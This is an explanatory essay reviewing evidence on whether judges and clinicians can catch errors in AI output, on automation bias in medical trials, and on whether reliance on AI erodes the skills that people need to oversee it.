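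Canadian judges also screen novel science, using factors their Supreme Court borrowed from *Daubert*, so they need much the same understanding of testing and error rates as US judges. Ontario seems readier than the US federal courts to write special rules for AI. Its Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes and was due to release them in November 2026 (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*). Ontario's rules may give American rule-makers some of the practical experience they say they lack.

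### What would help

Training is the easiest remedy to start with, but so far it is uneven. Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026) reported in June that the National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that supports state judiciaries, knew of no state court system that required judges to train in AI. Some county courts in California do require it, and New Jersey offers its judges training on the state's own AI system. About 350 judges have joined a group that teaches its members about AI. The National Center also offers a free course, and its *AI-generated evidence* provides short bench cards that judges can consult during a hearing.

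Even a short course can change how judges decide cases. Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu studied a brief economics programme that a large share of US federal judges attended between the 1970s and the 1990s. Afterwards, those judges used more economic language in their opinions and ruled against regulatory agencies more often. So it matters who teaches judges about AI, and a course funded by AI companies would be a poor choice. A good course would spend less time on writing prompts and more on error rates, and would have judges criticise real validation studies.

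A judge can also appoint a neutral expert under Federal Rule of Evidence 706, but few do. In a survey that the Federal Judicial Center published in 1993, only one in five federal trial judges had ever done so, and about half of those had done it just once. Judges were reluctant to interfere with the parties' presentation of their cases, and often realised too late that they needed help. Appointments can also be slow. When a federal judge convened four scientists in 1996 to review the evidence on silicone breast implants, they took about two years to report. Such a delay could cause problems in an AI case, because the company might withdraw the version at issue before the experts could test it.

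In German civil cases, the court normally chooses the expert. This avoids a contest between two hired witnesses, but a judge who knows too little to evaluate the evidence may also know too little to question the expert. German critics complain that judges tend to adopt their experts' conclusions. A neutral expert is most useful when both sides can still call their own experts.

Germany also has a specialist court for patents, where judges with degrees in science or engineering sit alongside judges trained in law. This works because patent disputes can all go to one court. But AI evidence will turn up in divorces, burglaries and dismissals, and it would make little sense to move a custody case to a technology court because one parent had submitted a doubtful recording. A specialist court might suit disputes about AI itself, such as whether a developer's testing was negligent. In other cases,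 a few technical advisers available to any judge could help more widely, and courts could replace them more easily than judges as the technology changed.

In the adversarial process, the opposing parties already do much of the checking, because each has a motive to expose the other's errors. Litigants, not court staff, caught the mistakes in both withdrawn federal rulings. Experiments in which two AI systems argue before a judge rely on the same idea, that it is easier to decide between two arguments than to find every flaw alone. *Deepfakes in Court* proposes a hearing well before trial at which both sides argue over the suspect material, which would give the party challenging a video time to find an expert.

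But the process fails when one side can't afford an expert or can't inspect the system. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court upheld a sentence from a judge who had seen a risk score from COMPAS, a program whose maker kept secret how it weighed its factors. And more than nine in ten federal convictions come from guilty pleas, so no jury hears the evidence in those cases. A defendant facing a false facial recognition match might accept a plea bargain before anyone asks about the error rate.

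If courts can do only one thing, I think they should make whoever offers AI evidence give the other side early access to the system and its test results, and should pay for an expert when a defendant can't. This would help even when the judge knows little about AI, because a defence expert could run the system on other photos and show the judge how often it was wrong.

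## Can clinicians catch the mistakes of systems that often outperform them?

Nobody seems to have tested whether judges can spot flawed AI evidence, but researchers have run many tests of whether doctors can spot flawed AI advice. They give doctors AI advice, some of it wrong, and count how often the doctors follow it. Medicine suits these experiments because a biopsy or an exam key can provide the right answer. The experiments test case-level oversight where it is hardest, because the AI system is often more accurate than the doctor checking it.

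### Taking good advice and refusing bad advice

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians from 21 countries each answer 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After answering each question, the physicians saw an AI system's answer and the passages it cited from clinical guidelines and a textbook. They rated whether each passage supported the AI's answer, then kept or changed their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

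That average combines two abilities, which the researchers also measured separately. "Relative AI reliance" is how often physicians adopted the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. "Relative self-reliance" is how often they kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. A perfect overseer would score 100% on both, while someone who always obeyed the AI would score 100% on the first and zero on the second. These physicians scored 64.3% on AI reliance and 64.6% on self-reliance. They were clearly not obeying blindly, but they gave up about a third of the correct answers that the AI contradicted.

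Both scores depended heavily on whether the physician thought that at least one cited passage supported the AI's answer:

| | Physician saw support in a citation | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice after a wrong first answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept a correct first answer against wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

### Why showing sources had both effects

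Showing sources is a common remedy for AI errors because it lets readers check claims. In this experiment, the AI was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question saw support in at least one passage, and 65.8% of the time when they saw none. A physician who trusts well-supported answers will therefore usually do better.

A few supported answers are still wrong, because a passage can cover the right disease and drug without answering the question. It might confirm, for example, that a cream treats rosacea, but not that it suits this patient's type of rosacea. The physician then has what looks like proof and less reason to keep looking.

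But the evidence for this harm is thin. It rests on 48 decisions, and the 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% runs from 17% to 53%. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so those already persuaded by it may have rated its sources more generously. Every answer came with citations, so we don't know how the physicians would have behaved without them. Chanda and colleagues suggest a better experiment that would pair right and wrong answers with good citations, merely relevant ones, or none.

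Other research suggests that explanations raise trust in both good and bad advice. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment by Ding and colleagues (2025) in which citations increased people's stated trust in AI answers even when they were random. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians reviewed 315 cases and in 84% of them preferred the reasoning of a model that showed its searches and calculations. They still sometimes ranked its wrong answers first. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023) in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

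A warning might help more than an explanation. A system could alert the physician when its search has found little, or when a passage is on the right subject but doesn't prove the answer. Chanda and colleagues recommend testing both ideas, though a system that can't detect when its evidence is weak would give poor warnings.

### Does training in AI protect doctors?

The most direct test of trained doctors is a trial that Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) report in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 participants, who practised in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual resources. Half received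 the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Physicians offered unaltered AI advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Participants did not have to look at the advice, but about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician.

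The average probably understates the harm from wrong recommendations, since three of the six cases in the flawed group contained no planted error. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the flawed group scored about 28 points lower on the others.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of the field, points out that the trial had no untrained group. The trial therefore shows that 20 hours of training did not make these doctors safe, but it cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. It may also have been an unfair test of AI literacy, because planted errors may not fall where a system usually goes wrong. A doctor who had learned ChatGPT-4o's real weaknesses might have trusted it on the cases the researchers had altered.

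Doctors trained to use language models can benefit from sound advice. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan that 58 such doctors completed. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for those with conventional resources only. But the trial did not measure whether they noticed the model's mistakes.

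### Does experience protect them?

Sánchez describes a 2023 study in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested whether experience helps radiologists catch an AI's mistakes. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. With each mammogram, they saw a rating that the researchers had written but attributed to a new AI product. The first 10 of these ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

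When the suggested rating was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%, so even the most experienced group was wrong in over half of these cases.

Experts did slightly better in later work. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports how nine readers responded when AI falsely marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, on brain scans. Inexperienced readers called 63.3% of these scans unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3% with the false marks. Very experienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable in both conditions. That result comes from only 30 readings in each condition, so experts may be more susceptible than it suggests.

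Inexperienced readers also seem to gain most when the AI is right. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study in Singapore, senior trainees found 55.4% of cancers without AI and 64.1% with it. Consultants went from 68.5% to 70.5%, a gain that could be due to chance. So a hospital can't assume that juniors who improve a lot with AI are also good at checking it.

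Age can be an advantage here, but clinicians who read an image correctly may still follow a wrong AI estimate. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which radiology trainees classified breast images and chose what to do next. In 19.4% of the cases where a trainee had classified the image correctly, the trainee still changed the patient's management to follow a wrong AI estimate.

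### False alarms and silence

A radiologist can check a spot that an AI system wrongly marks on a scan, but to catch a cancer the system misses, they have to search the whole image as carefully as if they had no AI. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues (2026), in which ten readers from the UK's breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI. The median share of AI-missed cancers that readers found fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors and tested only ten readers, but these were practising screeners, and even half that drop would matter.

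*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) describes a French experiment on double reading, in which two readers examine each mammogram in turn. Four radiologists reviewed the marks of a first reader, who was either a colleague or an AI system. Across both kinds of first reader, they removed 193 of 394 false alarms but found only 20 of the 52 cancers the first reader had missed, which may simply have been harder to see. They dismissed 63% of the AI's marks on harmless coarse calcium deposits but only 21% of those on benign masses.

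The same experiment gives some reason to doubt that people defer to machines in particular. Readers' odds of overturning a mistake were about twice as high when it came from the AI as when it came from a colleague. They corrected 19.1% of errors when they knew whether an AI or a colleague had gone first, compared with 13.6% when the researchers concealed this. In an earlier experiment by Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), which Sánchez also discusses, wrong advice was about as harmful when doctors believed it came from an AI as when they believed it came from a human expert. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to follow advice.

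Suspicion also led the French readers to dismiss 13 cancers that the first reader had marked correctly. Their extra scrutiny didn't make up for the AI flagging too many healthy breasts. Final accuracy was 80.8% when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did.

### The Swedish screening trial

Experiments with planted errors show how people can fail, but not whether a hospital should use AI. The best evidence on that question comes from a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them read it.

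AI-supported screening found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% in the control group. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. According to Sánchez, radiologists also had 44% fewer readings to do, a large reduction for a specialty that Lund University says is short of staff.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose between rounds or within two years of the last round. If the radiologists had trusted the AI's low scores too readily, there should have been more of these cancers with AI than without it. Instead, there were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the result makes a serious increase in missed cancers unlikely.

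Sensitivity can rise without a fall in interval cancers, because it is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 in the control group, and the extra 1.4 would have raised sensitivity to about 78% even if interval cancers had not fallen. Doctors would presumably have found some of the extra cancers later, at a worse stage, but others might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have made the woman ill) or deaths from breast cancer, so its results don't yet show how many there were of each kind.

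The trial also had no AI-only group. It shows that radiologists with this AI system outperformed pairs of radiologists without it, but not how many of the AI's mistakes the radiologists caught. Most of the gain could have come from the AI's marks, with the radiologists' checks adding little, or the radiologists may have rejected many wrong marks that would otherwise have alarmed healthy women.

### Doctor and AI against the AI alone

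In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors difficult written cases, with or without access to GPT-4. Access hardly helped the doctors, although GPT-4 alone did much better than they did. Some of the same researchers suspected that the doctors didn't know how to use the model, and built a version designed to make them engage with its reasoning.

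*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a system with 70 doctors in which the doctor and the AI each analysed a case, and the AI then compared the two analyses and criticised each diagnosis. Doctors scored 75% without AI, 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first. The AI alone scored 87%. This design helped the doctors, but they still didn't outperform the AI alone. Only 30 of the AI's own answers were graded, so the small gap between it and the assisted doctors could be due to chance.

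The four trials that allow the comparison give a similar picture:

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (median) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |
| Trained physicians in Pakistan | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

In the counts published by Chanda and colleagues, the AI gave the wrong answer in 92 of 736 decisions. The physicians rejected 31 of these wrong answers, always because their own first answer had been right. In the 44 cases where both the AI and the physician were wrong at first, no physician went on to find the right answer. The physicians also did not adopt 61 of the AI's correct answers. They caught some of the AI's errors, but refusing its good advice caused more wrong answers than refusing its bad advice prevented.

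epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary of an article in the medical journal JAMA, draws the uncomfortable conclusion that physician supervision may sometimes lower accuracy. Newer models could widen the gap. Chanda and colleagues used Llama-4 Scout because a hospital could run it on its own computers, but on a larger set of similar questions GPT-5 scored 93%. GPT-5 is itself more than a year old.

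Some of the most striking comparisons are less fair to doctors. Medical Economics reports one in which a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, who worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Written cases also give the AI everything the doctor knows. In a clinic, somebody has to notice that the patient is limping, ask about a drug that isn't in the notes and decide which test to order. These trials leave out that work, which may be where doctors contribute most.

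### Who should go first?

One safeguard against doctors anchoring on the AI's answer is to make them commit to their own first. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that people, including physicians, deferred to the AI more when they saw its recommendation first. But in the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second. Both results can be true because deferring to an AI that is right more often than the doctor raises the average score, even if the doctor sometimes accepts an error they would otherwise have caught.

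A doctor who answers first can also bias the AI's opinion. Everett and colleagues told the AI to analyse each case independently, but when the doctor's answer was already in the conversation, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48% of the cases they sampled, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A doctor who pastes in a diagnosis and asks for a second opinion may therefore just get the same diagnosis back. A hospital could avoid this fairly easily by having the doctor record a view where the AI can't see it.

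### From the experiment to the ward

Real AI tools are wrong less often than in these experiments, where planted errors made up 30% or even 50% of the advice. The results could therefore overstate how often AI misleads doctors. But they could also understate how likely doctors are to miss any given mistake, because people who rarely see an error may stop looking for one. Doctors may also take more care when a real patient's health is at stake than with a written case for a study, though they have less time for it in a busy clinic.

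The little evidence from real care is mixed. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which software could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's assistance from those of physicians who did not. That is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show that the physicians caught mistakes. They may have ignored the chatbot, or its output may have matched what they would have written anyway.

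A more worrying example comes from an older technology, the machines that record the heart's electrical activity and print a suggested diagnosis. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the machines' false diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and unnecessary drug treatment followed in 10% of cases. The clinicians corrected the other three-quarters, so their checks were useful but unreliable.

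Even a careful clinician can't see some failures. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone independent had evaluated it. Sánchez recounts that when independent researchers later tested it on more than 38,000 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A nurse would know that many alerts were false, but would get no sign from the model that it had missed a case.

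According to an opinion article that Sánchez cites, the body that handles negligence claims for the English health service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. A handful of claims can't show how often AI contributes to harm, and most trials can't either, because researchers usually make them large enough to detect a benefit but not a rare injury.

### Where a clinician's check is worth having

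A clinician's check is most useful when the mistake is visible and quick to verify. A radiologist can look at a spot the AI has marked and reject it in seconds. One doctor in the trial by Everett and colleagues noticed that the AI had described a patient as having a fever, although the recorded temperature was 99.6°F, and the AI immediately acknowledged the error. The doctor could catch this by looking at the case notes, without technical knowledge of AI.

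Sánchez suggests that this explains why AI has helped clinicians more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis. Checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one, so a doctor who can't solve a case often can't tell whether the AI has solved it. The idea is plausible and fits the 44 cases in which both were wrong, but nobody has tested it directly. The gains in the later trials by Everett and by the researchers in Pakistan also suggest that AI can help with open-ended diagnosis.

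For these harder cases, a doctor's sign-off on the AI's answer is weak protection. The doctor adds more by gathering information the system lacks, such as through a new examination or a test that would distinguish between two diagnoses, than by rereading its argument. A lab result can also show that both the doctor and the AI were wrong.

To catch findings the AI misses, a screening service could have radiologists read a random sample of low-risk mammograms before they see the AI's score, then compare the two. This would take some of the time that AI saves, and it works only while radiologists can still read well unaided. But in Sweden the AI cut the number of readings by 44%, so a service could use a tenth of that saving for these checks and still have about 40% fewer readings than before.

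## Does relying on AI wear away the skill needed to check it?

A radiologist who reads every mammogram with AI gets little practice at reading one without it. If the radiologist's skill declines as a result, they gradually become worse at checking the AI. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how automation could have this effect almost four decades before ChatGPT, and her argument is still more convincing than most of the evidence collected since.

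### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. It argues that designers who think of human operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operators the rest, which is mostly watching the system and taking over when it fails.

An operator who monitors an automated process rarely controls it by hand, so the skill fades. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to keep correcting. After monitoring for long enough, the experienced operator starts to perform like the inexperienced one. Knowledge fades too, because people can quickly recall only what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. When the system fails, something unusual has probably gone wrong, so an operator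 whose skill has faded needs more of it than normal.

Operators also lose their sense of what the plant is currently doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to a sudden alarm has no time for that.

Just watching the system is no easier. According to Bainbridge, even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also called it "an impossible task" for operators to check the decisions of a system that the company installed because it did the job better than they did.

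The first people to monitor an automated plant had usually run it by hand, so they could rely on skills their successors would never acquire. Bainbridge also concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators seldom have to step in.

This argument implies that skill will decline, but not how quickly or by how much. The decline matters much more if it takes three months than if it takes 30 years.

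### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling among doctors comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the live video. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

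In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced AI in colonoscopies in late 2021 (summarised in detail in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). After that, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used AI. The researchers compared only the examinations done without AI, in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

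The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 examinations without AI afterwards. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. The doctors found cancer in 6 patients before and 8 after, too few to compare.

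The study also reports odds ratios of 3.60 for being 60 or older and 1.78 for being male, which are easy to misread because they describe the patients rather than the doctors. Older people and men have more adenomas, so doctors find more in them. The researchers also included each doctor's sex and years since graduation in their analysis, but Zhou lists neither among the significant factors. With only 19 doctors, the study could easily have missed an effect of either.

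### Did the doctors lose skill?

The researchers did not randomly assign doctors or centres to start using AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. The share of patients who were women fell from 62% before AI to 55% after, but this should have raised the detection rate, so it does not explain the drop. The researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can affect detection considerably.

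In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced, so tired or hurried doctors might have missed more. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, a study of 1,700 procedures at a Montreal hospital, offers weak evidence against this explanation. The unaided detection rate was about 39% in a doctor's first three procedures of the day and 41% in later ones. But the study looked at normal working days, which are a poor test of the effects of nearly doubling a clinic's workload.

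Another reason for doubt is that doctors in the same Polish centres found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations when using AI, a lower rate than they had achieved on their own before it was introduced, Healthcare in Europe reports. The difference could be due to chance. If it is real, either these doctors had become less careful even with AI's help, or something unrelated to skill was lowering detection in those months.

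The study's counts also fit poorly with Bainbridge's mechanism, because the doctors had hardly stopped practising. They did 648 unaided examinations in the second period, only 18% fewer than in the first. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months.

A change of habit seems more likely than a loss of skill. Doctors used to waiting for the AI to mark a growth may search less actively on days when it is off, even though they still know how. In an earlier experiment by Troya and colleagues, AI reduced how far doctors' eyes travelled across colonoscopy video. This habit would still harm patients, but it should be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

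In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the change more favourably as "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors pay less attention to what the machine does reliably and more to other parts of the job. That could be harmless while the AI is running, but the study did not show that the doctors had improved at anything else. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had meant to generate hypotheses and that the field now needed trials to test whether the effect was real.

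### What later studies found

A Norwegian trial has since followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no significant difference between the results before AI and after its removal. Yuichi Mori was also an author of the Polish study. The Norwegian figures count examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so only changes within a row are comparable.

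| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI. Some of that gain seems to remain in the last column, but not after adjusting for differences between patients. Six of the 13 doctors got worse between the first and last phases, five got better and two stayed about the same.

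The trial doesn't rule out deskilling. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. The trial also tested the doctors after the AI was removed, whereas the Polish doctors switched between days with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is removed, which would fit a habit better than a lost skill.

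A Japanese study more closely matched the Polish conditions, because its doctors also alternated between rooms with and without AI. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 patients over three years and found no decline in unaided detection. Doctors who started with high detection rates improved, and the others stayed about the same. But improvement from three years of ordinary experience could have hidden a small harm from AI, and all the patients came from one centre.

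The Japanese result led to a further dispute in February 2026. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted that doctors had found more invasive cancers without AI than with it, and suggested that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. The Japanese team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that doctors had found only 31 such cancers without AI and 16 with it, and that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so doctors should have seen them either way. The team still found no evidence of deskilling in its own data, but said that studies of deskilling differed too much to support a firm conclusion.

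So far, one study suggests that experienced doctors become less skilled when they rely on AI, and two found no sign of this. The longest of the three studies lasted less than four years, which is short compared with a medical career.

### People who never learn the skill

Someone who trains with AI from the start may never acquire the skill that experienced doctors risk losing. The evidence for this is stronger than the evidence for skill loss, partly because researchers can randomly assign beginners to learn with or without AI.

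In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library that none of them had used. Most had coded for at least seven years, so they were beginners only with this library. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can tell that code is wrong and why. That is the skill an overseer of AI-written code needs most, and the group without AI probably gained it by running into more errors and fixing them.

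How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. The four who had it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. But the groups were tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the second group may have been more eager to learn from the start.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes the change in skill that such experiments measure as ΔK = K₁ − K₀, where K₀ is what a person can do without AI before a period of using it and K₁ is what they can do without AI afterwards. An employer usually sees only the work that people produce with AI, which can improve while ΔK is negative.

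In the largest classroom trial that Fan reviews, Bastani and colleagues gave some of about 1,000 high-school students a GPT-4 tutor for mathematics. Those students did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. Another group, whose tutor gave hints instead of answers, did 127% better in practice and showed no detectable loss in the exam.

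Other trials have had mixed results on whether AI helps or harms learning. In one by Barcaui, students who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. In one by Contractor and Reyes, access to an assistant raised unaided scores, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. The people who gained had mostly asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains when they could no longer use it. Fan concludes that nobody yet knows whether AI is eroding skills across the population.

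The evidence over longer periods is only observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Signs of reliance on AI were associated with slower growth in skill, except among users who had reached elite contests. Those contests ban AI, so the people who reach them may be those who use it without letting it replace practice.

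In medicine, the limited evidence on trainees is more encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six Polish doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies. With so few doctors, one unusually good trainee could account for much of the difference. A 2026 review of trials with trainees, *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, calls the effect of AI assistance on their later unaided performance the priority for future research.

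People may learn to find polyps and to debug programs in different ways. An AI that marks a polyp shows the trainee what to look for, while one that writes the whole program keeps the trainee from making errors and learning from them.

### What airline pilots show

Pilots have worked with heavy automation for decades, so they provide the best evidence of its long-term effects. In a 2016 study by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann, 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience or time since flight school did.

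In a 2014 American study, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even when they seldom practised them. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on did worse at these tasks.

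Neither study followed the same pilots over time, so other differences between the pilots may explain part of the results. If Casner's pattern holds more widely, it is worrying for people who oversee AI, because checking a diagnosis or a contract is much more like working out which instrument has failed than like holding a plane steady.

### Practice without AI

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly recommend scheduled work with the AI switched off. They also recommend that hospitals record doctors' performance with and without AI separately, which would cost little and show whether a problem exists.

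Doctors who practise without AI on real patients may miss growths that it would have found. A review of 44 trials, cited by Zhou, found adenoma detection rates of 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without it. At those rates, a clinic that switched the AI off for a tenth of its patients would find adenomas in about 8 fewer of every 1,000 patients overall. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, which also found a benefit at every skill level. But AI didn't measurably help the experienced doctors in Norway, so unaided practice would do their patients little harm. Radiologists can avoid the risk to patients altogether by practising on old scans whose outcomes are known.

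Nobody knows how much practice without AI is enough to maintain the skill. After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without it, but their unaided detection fell. If the cause was a habit of waiting for the machine, they may have needed feedback on how they searched more than extra hours of practice.

It is also hard to make people practise without AI when nobody is watching. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were not supposed to use AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did in the second, despite stricter warnings. A law firm can't stop a trainee from opening a chatbot on a phone as easily as a hospital can switch off an AI colonoscopy system.

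### Planted errors

Regular tests with planted errors would measure the skill an overseer needs. Airport security tests its screeners in a similar way. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and shows the screener immediately afterwards whether they missed one.

Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She cited an experiment in which people made the decisions themselves anyway, so checking the computer added to their work and performance got worse. Secretly planting errors in advice about real patients would also be dangerous, since a doctor might act on one. A hospital could avoid both problems by testing staff on past cases, telling them that some of the advice is wrong, and showing them the answers afterwards. The warning would probably make staff more alert than usual, so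 the results would show what they can catch at their best.

The tests would also have to be fairly long. If a doctor catches 8 of 10 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 44% to 97%. If they catch 40 of 50, it narrows to between 66% and 90%. A short annual quiz could identify someone who catches almost nothing, but it couldn't detect a gradual decline.

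### Answering before the AI does

When overseers record their own answer before seeing the AI's, they practise on every case. They also get feedback, but only if somebody eventually finds out which answer was right. The trial by Everett and colleagues suggests that this method may slightly reduce accuracy in the short run.

No long trial has tested whether answering a question before seeing the AI's answer preserves skill. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a logic-puzzle experiment, provides the closest evidence. People's performance after losing access to AI depended more on how much they had reasoned independently while they had it than on how often they had asked for help. This suggests that a quick guess before looking at the AI's answer would do little to preserve skill.

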